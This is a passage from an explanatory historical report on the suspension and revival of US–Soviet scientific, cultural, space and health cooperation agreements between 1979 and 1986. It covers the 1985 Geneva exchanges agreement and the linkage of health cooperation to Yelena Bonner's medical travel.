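# Restoring frozen US–Soviet science and space cooperation in the Gorbachev era

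## The agreements of the 1970s and the freeze of 1980–1985

From 1958, the United States and the Soviet Union ran their scientific, technical and cultural exchanges under written intergovernmental agreements. In the early 1970s, during détente (the easing of Cold War tension under Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev), they added eleven agreements for joint research in fields from cancer to spaceflight. The United States cut most of this work after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and four of the eleven agreements then expired. Much of the cooperation resumed between 1985 and 1989, after Mikhail Gorbachev took power and met Ronald Reagan at Geneva in November 1985. The United States and China have since faced a similar problem with their government talks on AI risk, which stopped after 2024 and resumed in 2026.

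### From visits to joint projects

The first exchanges agreement grew out of meetings at Geneva in 1955, where the Soviet Union and three Western powers discussed a programme of wider contacts. Moscow rejected a multilateral programme but offered to pursue parts of it bilaterally, according to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004). The two governments signed in January 1958. The agreement covered reciprocal visits in education, culture and information and, at Soviet request, exchanges between the two countries' academies of sciences. Two-year agreements continued the exchanges until 19 June 1973, when Nixon and Brezhnev signed a six-year one, according to *US-USSR General Exchanges Agreement* (1985), a White House fact sheet on the later Geneva agreement.

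Most fields had limits on how many people could travel and for how long. Moscow cared most about technology visits and Washington about culture and information, so American officials often withheld approval for technology visits to get the cultural and information exchanges they wanted. This was a mild form of linkage, which means making cooperation in one field depend on the other side's conduct in another.

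In 1970 and 1971 American officials began looking for more ambitious cooperation. GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed the result a few years later and described the change as one from exchanging visitors to solving problems together. The two governments cooperated through specialised agreements, each covering a single field. They signed four at Nixon's Moscow summit in May 1972 (environment, health, space, and science and technology), four in June 1973 (agriculture, transportation, the world ocean and atomic energy) and three in June 1974 (energy, housing and artificial-heart research).

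The science and technology agreement, for example, was overseen by a joint commission that was to meet at least once a year, alternating between Washington and Moscow. The State Department ran the American side, and the State Committee for Science and Technology ran the Soviet side. Under the commission, standing joint working groups of specialists each proposed and ran projects in one field. In July 1972 the two sides chose six broad areas, including water resources, chemical catalysis and the use of computers in management. The computer group, made up of four Americans and six Soviets, met in Washington from 11 to 18 October, visited several companies and a university institute, and signed a protocol listing topics to propose to the commission. Laboratories could begin work on a topic only after the commission approved it.

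Cooperation started slowly even though both leaders supported it. GAO counted nine project meetings under the science and technology agreement by December 1973, nineteen months after the signing, and at least five of them were on the same two projects. Most of the activity up to then had been negotiation over how to cooperate. Apart from the Apollo–Soyuz docking mission, none of the programmes GAO examined had its own funds, and the participating agencies paid for them out of budgets meant for other things.

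Renewal, by contrast, was easy. Each agreement ran for a fixed term, commonly five years, and the governments could extend it by exchanging diplomatic notes, without negotiating a new text. This also made the expiry date a convenient time to apply pressure. In 1978, Washington was already offering only a 180-day extension of the oceans agreement and withholding the full three years until Soviet performance improved, as Horelick (1978) told the director of the CIA in *Soviet-U.S. Bilateral Agreements*.

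### What stopped

The exchanges agreement went first. Talks on renewing it had already broken down in late 1979, and after the invasion of Afghanistan the United States ended them, so the agreement ran out in December with nothing to replace it. The Carter administration treated the eleven specialised agreements differently. It cancelled none of them. It postponed all high-level meetings, shelved new projects and made agencies clear the remaining exchanges case by case. Interagency reports in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Treaties & Agreements*, a folder from the files of Reagan's Soviet adviser Jack Matlock, put exchanges in the first half of 1980 at a quarter of their level a year earlier. Energy, agriculture and transportation stopped altogether, and a $10 million piece of American generating equipment stayed at home. Yet in May 1980 the National Security Council approved a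 three-year extension of the transportation agreement, under which nothing at all was then happening. The aim was to keep the framework in place so that exchanges could grow again if politics allowed. (The US National Academy of Sciences, or NAS, a private body, separately suspended its joint seminars over the exile of the physicist Andrei Sakharov.)

Reagan went further after the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981. In a statement on 29 December (Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, 1981), he held Moscow responsible for the repression and announced that the United States would not renew exchange agreements that were due for renewal soon, including those on energy and on science and technology. He also promised a review of all the others. The space agreement expired first, in May 1982, followed by the energy agreement on 28 June and the science and technology agreement on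 7 July.

The last setback came in September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines passenger jet. The United States broke off talks on extending the transportation agreement, whose working groups had recently dealt only with civil aviation. It also dropped its three-month-old plans to negotiate a new exchanges agreement.

### What stood in March 1984

A March 1984 State Department draft, in another folder of the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Treaties & Agreements*, lists seven specialised agreements as still operative. The table shows them alongside the four that were no longer operative. Its last column draws on a State Department status paper, written around the start of 1984, that compares American participation in 1979 and 1982.

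| Agreement | Signed | Status in March 1984 | Expiry date | American participation, 1982 as share of 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 23 May 1972 | In force | 23 May 1987 | 45% |
| Health | 23 May 1972 | In force | 23 May 1987 | 54% (with artificial heart) |
| Science and technology | 24 May 1972 | Lapsed | 7 July 1982 | 11% |
| Space | May 1972 | Lapsed | 18 or 24 May 1982 | no figure |
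| Agriculture | 19 June 1973 | In force, dormant | 19 June 1988 | 21% |
| World ocean | 19 June 1973 | In force, dormant | 15 December 1984 | 5% |
| Transportation | June 1973 | Lapsed | 19 June 1983 | 50% |
| Atomic energy | 21 June 1973 | In force | 20 June 1986 | 75% |
| Energy | June 1974 | Lapsed | 28 June 1982 | 0% |
| Housing | 28 June 1974 | In force | 28 June 1989 | no figure |
| Artificial heart | 28 June 1974 | In force | 28 June 1987 | 54% (with health) |

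A single report to Congress gives two dates for the space agreement, 18 May in its summary and 24 May in NASA's chapter, but the difference doesn't matter here. The status of the transportation agreement is less clear. Its term ended on 19 June 1983, but a draft dated 26 August 1983 in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Exchanges Agreement* folder still lists it among eight current agreements, presumably because officials expected to extend it. It was no longer on the list by March 1984.

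Efforts to replace the four missing agreements varied by field. A new space agreement followed in April 1987, and its text, reproduced in the Aerospace Corporation's *Cooperation in Peaceful Use of Space* (1987), refers to the exchanges agreement signed at Geneva. In science and technology, the two sides discussed a narrower agreement. According to Stec's *U.S., Soviets Explore New Basic Science Pact*, the Americans wanted to limit it to basic science, while the Soviet State Committee at first asked to restore the 1972 agreement, which included applied research. Transportation was under discussion in late 1986, when officials wrote a paper on proposed exchanges in "basic sciences, space, and transportation", listed in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *US-USSR Bilateral* folder. That title does not mention energy, the only one of the four fields with no sign of an attempt at revival.

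### Lapsed and dormant

A lapsed agreement has expired and has no legal force, while a dormant one is still in force but the two sides do little or nothing under it. To restart cooperation after a lapse, officials have to draft a new text, clear it with the agencies and get the other government to sign. Either side can use the occasion to ask for different terms, as the Americans did over science and technology. Reviving a dormant agreement takes much less work. An early-1984 State Department list of possible next steps, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library papers, includes naming an American co-chairman for the environment commission, accepting a standing Soviet invitation to its next meeting, and rescheduling a visit by the director of the National Institutes of Health. Washington could take the first step on its own, and none required a new agreement.

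Dormancy also did gradual damage, though, because the ban on high-level contacts kept the joint committees from meeting. New projects needed a committee's approval, so existing projects ran to completion and nothing replaced them. The environment agreement got through 1980 fairly well because its committee had met in December 1979, just before the invasion, and approved a full year's programme. The agriculture committee was due to meet in January 1980, but the Americans called the meeting off, and the Soviet side then refused every exchange until a high-level meeting took place. The American secretariat offered to plan by letter instead, without success.

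By early 1984 officials could see the same decline in fields that had held up better. Thirteen American scientists had sailed to the Antarctic on a Soviet research ship in late 1981, using ship time worth about $1.25 million, but in 1983 the oceans agreement supported only a few routine visits. The environment agreement had no American co-chairman, so the Environmental Protection Agency struggled to arrange even trivial business. Several health projects were due to finish within three years, with no successors planned. The status paper describes five agreements for which Washington had "retained the cooperative structure while watching them atrophy".

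Work did not always end when an agreement lapsed. In 1982, the last full year before the transportation agreement expired, activity under it was at half its 1979 level, while activity under the oceans agreement, which remained in force throughout, was at a twentieth. Some projects were moved to another agreement or were already covered by one. A memorandum between the US National Bureau of Standards and the Academy of Sciences of the USSR (the Soviet Academy, the state body that ran most basic research institutes) began under the science and technology agreement, and Washington planned to renew it after that agreement expired. It was an agency-level agreement, which is made between two working bodies and can outlast the agreement between their governments. NASA had several of these. Officials also proposed moving a project on polymer concretes from the expired science and technology agreement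 to the housing agreement. An American participant had used what he learned from the project to win a contract for building MX missile bases.

A remnant is anything that survives a freeze and can help with a restart, such as an agreement still in force, an agency-level agreement, a running project, a multilateral body, a budget line, or a personal contact. In March 1984 the Americans and Soviets had many remnants, some in better condition than others.

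### Measuring the speed of a revival

How long a revival took depends heavily on when the count starts. In June 1983 Secretary of State George Shultz, with Reagan's authorisation, proposed talks on a new exchanges agreement to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Moscow accepted on 15 July, but Washington dropped the matter until the following year after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in September. The two governments signed the agreement at Geneva on 21 November 1985, 29 months after Shultz's offer. The White House fact sheet for the signing describes a process of a year and a half, counted from June 1984, when Reagan announced that the United States was ready to negotiate. Both counts are correct, but the shorter one leaves out the failed attempt of 1983.

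The first clock starts when one government, with authority from the top, first proposed to the other that they restart work in a given field. The second starts at the Geneva summit of November 1985. It gives every field the same starting date and comes closer to showing how quickly officials could move once their leaders wanted results. However, it ignores earlier efforts, so the exchanges agreement counts as taking zero months even though it followed more than two years of trying.

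This report measures each interval to two endpoints, signature and the first joint activity, which can be a committee meeting, a working visit or an experiment. Using signature alone would make an agreement that then produced nothing look better than it was, and it would not work for a dormant agreement, which needs no new signature. The 1972 science and technology agreement provides a rough benchmark for the time to first joint activity. Its computer group first met a little under five months after the signing, when both governments were willing and there was no freeze to recover from.

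## The exchanges agreement signed at Geneva in 1985

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the General Exchanges Agreement in November 1985, 29 months after Shultz's offer. The shooting down of the Korean airliner delayed the agreement by about six months, and bargaining over the text took more than eighteen. Gorbachev was in power for only the last eight of those 29 months.

### From the offer to the signing

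Yuri Andropov led the Soviet Union when Shultz made his offer in June 1983 and when Moscow accepted it a month later. After the shootdown in September, Washington suspended its preparations but did not withdraw the offer, so when officials returned to it in 1984, Moscow had already accepted.

The National Security Council, which coordinates foreign policy for the president, revived the project in a memorandum of 12 March 1984. Eleven days later the State Department and the US Information Agency (USIA, which ran American cultural programmes abroad) delivered a negotiating strategy, a complete draft agreement and a draft three-year programme of exchanges, all now in the Reagan Library's *Treaties & Agreements*. Jack Matlock, Reagan's Soviet adviser, thought the package was negotiable. He expected Moscow to accept American exhibitions, resist giving Americans time on Soviet television, and perhaps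 ask, as it had in 1979, for formal assurances that the United States would return would-be defectors.

By early May Shultz and Dobrynin had agreed to hold the talks in Moscow. The Americans preferred Moscow because Soviet negotiators would be close to their superiors and could get decisions faster. On 4 May the State Department sent the embassy its instructions, with draft texts to hand over. Reagan announced the plan on 27 June in Washington, at a Kennan Institute conference on exchanges. The year and a half that the White House later cited therefore starts several weeks after the embassy received its instructions.

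Raymond Benson, the embassy's counsellor for press and cultural affairs, ran the day-to-day talks for the Americans, and Aleksandr Churlin, deputy head of the Soviet Foreign Ministry's cultural relations department, led the Soviet team. Embassy cables in a later folder of the Reagan Library's *Treaties & Agreements* show that they met about twice a week in September 1984 and went through the two drafts article by article. They finished a first reading of the general agreement on 4 October. Tourism, sport and most of the administrative clauses caused little disagreement, but television, exhibitions and airline flights were still in dispute, and the governments took another thirteen months to sign. The programme they signed covered 1986 to 1988 instead of 1985 to 1987, as both sides' drafts had proposed.

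Drafting was quick because officials had old texts to work from. The instructions of 4 May describe the American drafts as "generally similar in content to previous exchanges agreements", and one article in the March version still carries a note referring to the 1979 text. But this saved only weeks in a process that took more than two years, most of which was spent on the changes each side wanted.

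Gorbachev can take only part of the credit for this revival, because the talks began before he took power. Moscow accepted the offer under Andropov and argued over the clauses under Konstantin Chernenko. A new leader and a summit may well explain why the last disputes ended when they did, since a summit gives negotiators a deadline and their superiors a reason to concede.

### What Washington wanted

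The Americans' top priorities were travelling exhibitions and access to Soviet television. USIA's exhibitions on American life had drawn millions of Soviet visitors, and the strategy paper proposed at least two in three years, each showing for a month in six cities. The Americans also asked for at least six television appearances a year by official representatives of each country, including one by the head of state. They were prepared to leave without an agreement if they did not get enough of this. Benson told Churlin that exhibitions were part of the "irreducible core" of any exchange agreement.

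Both demands reflected a complaint about reciprocity. An American impresario could book a Soviet ballet company without asking Washington, and an American university could invite a Soviet lecturer. Soviet hosts could not invite Americans independently, because the state controlled concert halls, universities and broadcasting. Officials warned in the strategy paper that without an intergovernmental agreement, Moscow could make separate deals with private American sponsors and still refuse Americans access to the Soviet Union. An agreement would allow Washington to make tours by Soviet companies conditional on an equal number of American tours.

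The State Department planned to enforce reciprocity through visas. Its Office of Soviet Union Affairs was to act as a clearing house for all exchanges under the agreement, and the department hoped to repeal or change the McGovern Amendment, a law that weakened its control over visas for Soviet visitors. The March draft repeated the phrase "strict and full reciprocity" in article after article. By May the drafters had softened many of these passages, but the embassy noticed that the constant references to reciprocity still grated on the Soviet team. Churlin maintained that a single mention in the first article was enough.

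Washington also wanted fewer Soviet scientists in the university exchanges. The Soviet side concentrated its places on the natural and physical sciences, while most of the Americans who went studied Russian history, politics or literature. The American draft therefore capped natural and physical scientists at half of each side's participants. Under the embassy's instructions, negotiators were also to pay full attention to reducing unauthorised technology transfers.

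The American draft of May would have let each country open a cultural centre with a public library in the other's capital. The State Department told the embassy that it expected no Soviet interest and had included the idea to give negotiators room to make concessions.

### What Moscow wanted

In its 1984 counterdraft, the Soviet government tried to restore the arrangements of the 1970s. The counterdraft opened by referring to the basic principles of relations that Nixon and Brezhnev had signed in May 1972; the American draft did not mention them. Soviet drafters listed science and technology first among the fields of cooperation, while the Americans had begun with education and culture. The Soviets proposed no cap on natural scientists. They also wanted both governments to promote new agreements on science and technology, one of the four fields in which agreements had lapsed.

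Churlin wanted to start from the 1979 drafts, which he described as largely agreed. Benson answered that the two sides had agreed on nothing in 1979 and that only the 1984 drafts were under discussion. The choice of drafts mattered because the embassy regarded the 1979 Soviet texts as restrictive, and because whichever side set the baseline could make the other's proposals look like new demands that required a concession in return.

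The Soviet side pressed hardest on airlines. Aeroflot, the Soviet carrier, had no regular flights to the United States at the time, and the counterdraft included a clause under which each government would help the other's national carriers to operate. Churlin's colleague Yuri Kapralov called the resumption of flights a "key" question for carrying out any agreement. Soviet concert agencies could pay Aeroflot in roubles but would need scarce hard currency to buy seats on foreign airlines. Churlin also asked the Americans to imagine the Moscow Circus changing planes in the Netherlands with its elephants and horses.

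Benson accepted that the matter was important but refused to settle it in these talks. The embassy saw the clause as an attempt to use the exchanges agreement to win back landing rights. The governments eventually dealt with the two subjects separately but at around the same time. They had already begun air negotiations at Geneva. They initialled an exchange of notes in February 1986, and Aeroflot and Pan American both started flights in April, according to the CIA's *US-Soviet Bilateral Exchanges Since the Geneva Summit* (1986). Moscow signed the exchanges agreement before Aeroflot's flights began, but it had good reason to expect them soon.

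The Soviet team conceded almost nothing on television in 1984. Churlin did not object in principle to foreign officials appearing on Soviet television, and pointed out that some already had, but he would not commit the state broadcaster to a specific number of appearances. He also rejected a clause to help foreign broadcasters reach their sources of information, even after Benson offered to make it subject to each country's laws. He argued that relations were poor and that the agreement should not promise more than Moscow could deliver. Benson replied that a better agreement was a way to improve relations.

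Exhibitions were easier to negotiate, since Churlin objected mainly to having details in the general agreement. He wanted vague wording there and the numbers in the programme. He also complained that an American exhibition in Zaporozhye had occupied the local sports hall for three months and that Soviet organisers had struggled with the cost of advertising in the United States.

Other Soviet proposals concerned control over visiting scholars and loaned art. The Soviets wanted Americans to place visiting young Soviet scholars in groups of at least three, or two in exceptional cases. They also wanted agreements on art loans to cover immunity from claims by possible previous owners. Soviet museums risked such claims because their collections included paintings taken from private owners after the revolution.

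### How much of the old text came back

The last programme before the freeze covered 1977 to 1979, under the exchanges agreement of June 1973. The table compares its main numbers with those in the American draft of March 1984 and the Soviet counterdraft. The 1984 figures are opening positions, so the programme the governments signed may differ from both.

| Item | Programme for 1977–79 | American draft, 1984 | Soviet counterdraft, 1984 |
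|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate students and young researchers, each way | At least 40 a year | At least 40 a year | At least 40 a year |
| Professors on shorter research visits, each way | At least 10 a year | At least 10 a year | At least 10 a year |
| Cap on natural and physical scientists | None | Half | None |
| Major performing groups over three years, each way | At least 10 | At least 10 | No number |
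| Travelling exhibitions over three years, each way | One or two | Two | One |
| Official television appearances, each way | None | Six a year | None |

The academic numbers are the same in all three texts, including the ceiling of 50 person-months for visiting professors. Whole sentences were also reused, such as one on how far a host country should go to meet a visiting company's wishes about dates and cities. The Soviet drafters kept more of the old wording than the Americans did. For example, they kept a clause committing the United States to encourage the study of Russian under the summit communiqué of May 1972.

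Neither side disputed the basic structure, in which a general agreement set the fields and principles and a three-year programme set the numbers. The governments kept that structure at Geneva. *Union of Soviet Socialist Republics–United States* (1986), the American Society of International Law's reprint, lists a general agreement, whose full title names scientific and technical fields before educational and cultural ones, followed by an implementing agreement for 1986–1988.

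The second article mattered most for science. In both drafts, the governments took note of the seven specialised agreements still in force and reaffirmed their commitment to carry them out. The Soviet draft also promised to renew or extend them. The reaffirmation served a political purpose but had no legal effect, since the agreements were already binding. Agencies had spent five years under orders to keep contacts low, and they learned from a commitment endorsed by both leaders that the orders had changed.

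Some agencies had resumed high-level contacts before the exchanges agreement was signed. In their joint statement at Geneva, Reagan and Gorbachev described recent visits by the heads of agriculture, housing and environment ministries as useful (Reagan Library, 1985). The ban on high-level meetings, which had deprived the dormant agreements of new projects, had therefore already ended in those fields, and the general agreement confirmed a policy change that was under way.

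The same article encouraged the NAS and the Soviet Academy to conclude or renew their own agreements, and encouraged further agreements in other fields "within the framework of this Agreement". This gave negotiators a basis for replacing a lapsed agreement, and the 1987 space agreement refers to the 1985 agreement.

Two procedural clauses affect how such an agreement survives a period of bad relations. Both sides accepted the first, which let a programme serve as the basic guideline for the next three years so that negotiators who ran late would not have to start from scratch. The second required the two sides to meet for a general review. Benson wanted a meeting at least once a year, as in every previous agreement, and called it absolutely necessary. Churlin preferred to meet as needed. After much discussion he agreed to consider putting review meetings back into the general agreement, but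 he kept asking for flexibility. A fixed annual date makes it harder for either government to let contacts lapse without announcing it, which is presumably a reason both to want one and to resist it.

### What had continued without an agreement

University exchanges had never stopped. After 1979, the International Research and Exchanges Board (IREX), a private American body with substantial government funding, kept sending scholars to the Soviet Union and placing Soviet scholars in American universities, though fewer than before. It worked with the Soviet Ministry of Higher Education and coordinated closely with USIA and the American embassy. Hundreds of Americans a year also travelled to the Soviet Union under private programmes, mostly to study Russian for academic credit.

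The two governments also still distributed their magazines, *America Illustrated* and *Soviet Life*, in each other's countries, although Soviet distributors were returning about 10,000 supposedly unsold copies of each issue of the American one. Soviet performing groups remained interested in touring, and by 1984 American impresarios were interested again.

IREX was an especially useful remnant because it still had a working relationship with its Soviet counterpart. Its representative was in Moscow in September 1984, during the government negotiations, and discussed possible archive projects with the ministry. Benson could then tell Churlin what a new clause on archives might cover in practice. When Churlin remarked that organisations on both sides already met often, Benson agreed and cited the meetings that IREX and the ministry held at least once a year. Both sides' drafts assigned the academic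 exchanges to IREX and the ministry. For university scholars, the agreement therefore gave official backing and a guaranteed minimum to exchanges that were already running.

The survival of IREX also weakened the American negotiating position, because Moscow could get some of what it wanted, including places for scientists, without an intergovernmental agreement. The State Department feared private deals for this reason.

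### The first results

The agreement took effect on signature. The first follow-up came less than six weeks later, in December 1985, when Charles Wick, the director of USIA, met the Soviet culture minister in Moscow to discuss specific exchanges and the jamming of American radio broadcasts.

Cultural exchanges came first. Impressionist paintings from the National Gallery in Washington went on show at the Hermitage in Leningrad on 1 February 1986, ten weeks after the signing, though the museums had presumably begun planning well before the agreement was signed. The Russian-born pianist Vladimir Horowitz visited Moscow in April. In May a return exhibition opened in Washington and the Kirov Ballet began a month's tour of the United States and Canada.

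Reagan and Gorbachev set out the more ambitious plans in their joint statement, which listed new kinds of exchange, including shared software for schools, scholarships for outstanding students, visiting professors, more sports meetings and renewed cooperation against cancer. They told their agencies to work out specific programmes and promised to review the results at their next meeting.

Progress was slower on the programmes that private American organisations would run. Stephen Rhinesmith, who coordinated the initiative for USIA, discussed 36 of them in Moscow from 17 to 21 March 1986. The CIA memorandum records that the two sides signed nothing. By 5 August, eight and a half months after Geneva, another week of talks had brought agreement on 13 programmes, and the two sides were actively discussing about 19 more, according to a White House statement published by the Reagan Library (1986).

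Representatives of 28 private American organisations met the Soviet delegation during those talks. In 1984 officials had wanted an agreement partly because they distrusted private deals with Moscow. By 1986 the White House was calling private participation essential, now that the government was arranging the meetings.

The 13 programmes covered education, higher education, health, sport and culture. The Soviet delegation came from the Foreign Ministry and the ministries for those fields, and the White House named no one from the Soviet Academy or the State Committee for Science and Technology among its members. Joint scientific research outside health had to restart through other channels. This was intentional, since the State Department had noted in March 1984 that separate agreements covered science and technology.

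### The objection that exchanges favoured Moscow

Seven weeks after the summit, Mikhail Tsypkin attacked the agreement in *US Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow* (1986), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington. He saw it as merely a revival of the earlier agreement, which had lapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and which he thought had been a bad bargain.

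Tsypkin's complaint was about who travelled. IREX exchanges from 1958 to 1983 involved almost equal numbers, with 1,742 Americans and 1,770 Soviets. IREX dates from 1968, so the total must include a predecessor's exchanges. But the typical American was a young specialist in Soviet politics, history, language or culture, while many of the Soviets were scientists and engineers from institutes that trained weapons specialists. Tsypkin's strongest example was Sergei Gubin, who studied fuel-air explosives at the University of Michigan in 1976–77 under a professor who advised the US Navy. Gubin continued to work on such weapons after going home.

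Tsypkin disputed the usual defence of the exchanges, that Soviet visitors learned nothing they could not read in journals. Soviet theory was already strong, Tsypkin argued, but industry had trouble turning it into hardware. It lacked practical know-how, which people pass on in person. A Soviet commission coordinated military research across ministries, the Academy and universities, so it could direct what visitors learned to the people who needed it. Soviet secrecy rules kept those visitors from saying much in return.

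This is a serious argument about incentives, and the Gubin case shows that the danger was real. It is weaker on the scale of the danger, because Tsypkin's named cases show what visitors studied and why the Soviet military would care, but not how much any visit contributed to a weapon. His three detailed examples also date from between 1976 and 1981. He acknowledged that the State Department had since become more selective, and that IREX had got Moscow to accept more Americans working on contemporary Soviet affairs, perhaps as a result. In that respect, the reciprocal bargain was working roughly as its American supporters intended. The two sides of the debate still disagreed about how much access to American laboratories to give in exchange for a closer view of Soviet society.

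Tsypkin also worried that federal agencies would take the new agreement as a signal to encourage exchanges whatever the consequences. He wanted a bipartisan committee reporting to Congress, a Defense Department review before any agency funded an exchange or accepted a Soviet participant, and a rule tying the number of Soviet scientists to the number of American specialists allowed to work freely in the Soviet Union.

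The Reagan administration had dealt with much the same worry two years earlier, when it drafted the proposed cap on natural scientists, the State Department clearing house and the instructions on technology transfer. An intelligence committee set up in 1981 already screened Soviet nominees in science and technology and advised the State Department on their visas. These safeguards predate Tsypkin's paper, but they show how the administration's position differed from his. The administration accepted that exchanges carried a risk and left the State Department to weigh it case by case. Tsypkin wanted the Pentagon and Congress involved because he thought the agencies that ran exchanges were too attached to them to judge the risk.

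## Health and artificial-heart research, resumed in 1986

The health agreement of 1972 and the artificial-heart agreement of 1974 stayed in force throughout the freeze, so they did not need a new text and two signatures, as the exchanges agreement did. Doctors in both countries kept working under them. To restart the rest of the cooperation, Washington only had to lift its own ban on high-level contacts. It did so on 10 March 1986, nearly two years after it first approved the idea. In between, it made the restart depend on whether Moscow would let Yelena Bonner, the wife of the exiled physicist Andrei Sakharov, go abroad for medical treatment.

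### One committee for two agreements

The health agreement grew out of talks at a World Health Organization meeting and first covered cancer, heart disease and environmental health, according to the Becker Medical Library's *Comrades in Science*. By 1981 the two sides had added arthritis, influenza and hepatitis, eye disease, mental health and a few smaller topics. The artificial-heart agreement was separate, but the Joint Committee for Health Cooperation planned the work under both agreements, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the US government's medical research agency) reported on both.

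The committee had met seven times by early 1979, roughly once a year. In April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, wrote to Shultz that more than five years had passed since its last formal meeting (Reagan Library, *Matlock Chron February 1986 (3)*, 1986). By her account, that meeting took place at least eight months before the invasion of Afghanistan, so the committee may already have been overdue for another when the freeze began.

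### Research during the freeze

A report to Congress in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library papers shows how the reduced effort was divided in fiscal years 1981 and 1982 (October 1980 to September 1982). The table combines the two years and counts each day of a visit as eight hours.

| Field | American hours in the USSR | Soviet hours in the US | American spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease and artificial heart | 2,952 | 9,312 | $1,114,000 |
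| Influenza and hepatitis | 1,320 | 4,752 | $72,000 |
| Individual exchanges in other fields | 1,056 | 4,008 | $179,000 |
| Cancer | 648 | 2,784 | $86,000 |
| Environmental health | 528 | 1,896 | $68,000 |
| Arthritis | 96 | 1,152 | $17,000 |
| Eye disease | 240 | 240 | $3,000 |
| Mental health | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Biomedical communications | 0 | 0 | $0 |

The total rose by about a quarter from the first year to the second, even though American spending fell from roughly $842,000 to $697,000. These figures are rough. NIH, for example, listed no long-term exchanges but also described a Soviet virologist who spent six months at an American cancer institute.

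Heart research suffered least from the freeze, probably because its main projects were long studies that had started earlier. One followed 1,648 patients with advanced coronary disease, about a third of them Soviet. American surgeons gave one group bypass operations, while Soviet doctors treated similar patients with an intensive course of drugs. Each country also had a reference group on conventional treatment. The researchers first had to check that these two groups fared alike. If they did, any difference in results between surgery and drugs was less likely to come from some other difference between the countries. A centre in Seattle collected the data, and follow-up was to continue until June 1983.

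Another project compared blood fats in people screened at nine American clinics and two Soviet ones. The Soviet samples had higher levels of HDL cholesterol, which doctors associate with longer life, and the researchers began looking for the reason. They had started a second survey, of men and women aged 20 to 69, in 1978 and continued screening through both rounds of American sanctions, finishing in May 1982.

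The artificial-heart teams exchanged equipment. The Americans received a Soviet control system in July 1981, and three Soviet specialists came the next month to help test it on the bench and in living subjects. The Americans sent materials for implants in return. In May 1982 the two sides published a joint paper comparing American and Soviet artificial hearts in laboratory tests.

Cancer specialists in both countries planned parallel early trials of CBDCA, a platinum compound now called carboplatin, and Soviet regulators approved giving American supplies of the drug to Soviet patients. In environmental health, each side exposed rats to low levels of microwave radiation over a long period. Both found changes in blood and behaviour that American researchers had not seen before at such low exposures. The result mattered because Soviet exposure limits were a thousand times stricter than American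 ones.

There was little activity in other fields. The Americans did nothing in mental health, which had become politically sensitive because of reports that Soviet psychiatrists treated dissidents as mental patients. In biomedical communications, the Soviet side had failed to carry out activities agreed several years earlier. In mid-1982 the United States also suspended individual exchanges to review who was benefiting from them.

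That review reflected a real imbalance. Over the two years, Soviet visitors spent about three and a half times as many hours in the United States as Americans spent in the Soviet Union. American coordinators thought Moscow was gaining more from the cancer programme, although they still wanted access to Soviet drugs. The heart specialists were more positive and reported that relationships built over years were beginning to benefit the American side.

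Only the high-level contacts under the health agreements were dormant, but by 1984 their absence was affecting laboratory work too. Heckler told Shultz that fewer good American scientists were willing to go to the Soviet Union, and that without high-level contacts it was hard to find new projects worth doing.

### The Bonner condition

Heckler had asked her department to review the programme after Reagan called for better relations with Moscow in a speech on 16 January 1984. She proposed that the Surgeon General, C. Everett Koop, visit the Soviet Union that summer. James Wyngaarden, the director of NIH, would follow in October, making the trip that Washington had called off a year earlier after the Soviets shot down the Korean airliner. The joint committee would then meet in the United States in late 1984 or early 1985.

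The National Security Council approved the reactivation on 5 May 1984, eleven days after her letter, but said that the committee should not meet and joint work should not expand while Moscow was refusing to let Bonner seek treatment abroad. It authorised Heckler to tell the Soviet health minister about the decision at the World Health Assembly in Geneva that month. She was also to tell him privately that Bonner's case would affect American willingness to do more. The two sides could set a date for the committee to meet if Bonner was allowed to leave. Otherwise, the State Department had to seek new instructions before going ahead.

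This explains a confusing line in the CIA's memorandum of 23 May 1986, which describes the two agreements as "agreed upon in May 1984". Both agreements dated from the 1970s, and the governments concluded no new one in 1984. That May, the American government gave a conditional internal approval.

The condition remained in place for about twenty months. On 23 January 1986 the State Department told the White House that Moscow had let Bonner leave, and recommended taking the next step. Officials still worried about Sakharov's situation and whether Bonner could rejoin him, and they thought she might reveal something in the West that would make cooperation look unwise. They proposed sending Wyngaarden first, then Koop, and holding the committee meeting in late 1986 if there were "no further complications".

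Jack Matlock endorsed the plan on 13 February and drafted a short reply. The White House sent it with his wording unchanged on 10 March, as the signed copy in the Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron March 1986 (3)* (1986) shows. This is the reactivation that the CIA reported. No Soviet official signed or needed to sign anything. Washington took nearly seven weeks to approve the plan internally, even though neither Matlock nor the colleagues he consulted objected.

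The Bonner condition was an unusually well-designed form of linkage. It concerned one named person and one decision, which Moscow could take at any time and others could easily verify. Broader demands, such as better Soviet behaviour in Poland, gave officials no clear point at which to say they had been met. The condition also suited the subject, since a government that wanted to cooperate in medicine was preventing a woman from getting medical care.

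There is much less reason to think that the condition worked. Washington was withholding only a committee meeting and some extra projects while existing research continued, so Moscow lost little by refusing. By the time Bonner left, Gorbachev had larger reasons to improve relations, and the Geneva summit probably mattered more than the health committee. The condition also delayed a meeting that Heckler's department wanted.

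In 1984 the National Security Council had treated Bonner's departure as enough to set a date for the committee. In 1986, with that condition met, the State Department wanted two visits first. It also planned for Wyngaarden to tell his hosts that better treatment of Sakharov and other dissident scientists would help cooperation further. This was a softer request, since the visits could go ahead without it, but a Soviet official could reasonably have concluded that each concession would lead to another demand.

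### Visits, a late committee meeting and new partners

During his talks in Moscow later in March 1986, Rhinesmith made the first proposal after the reactivation. He suggested that both countries launch the cancer initiative announced at Geneva by televising a public education programme on cancer at the same time.

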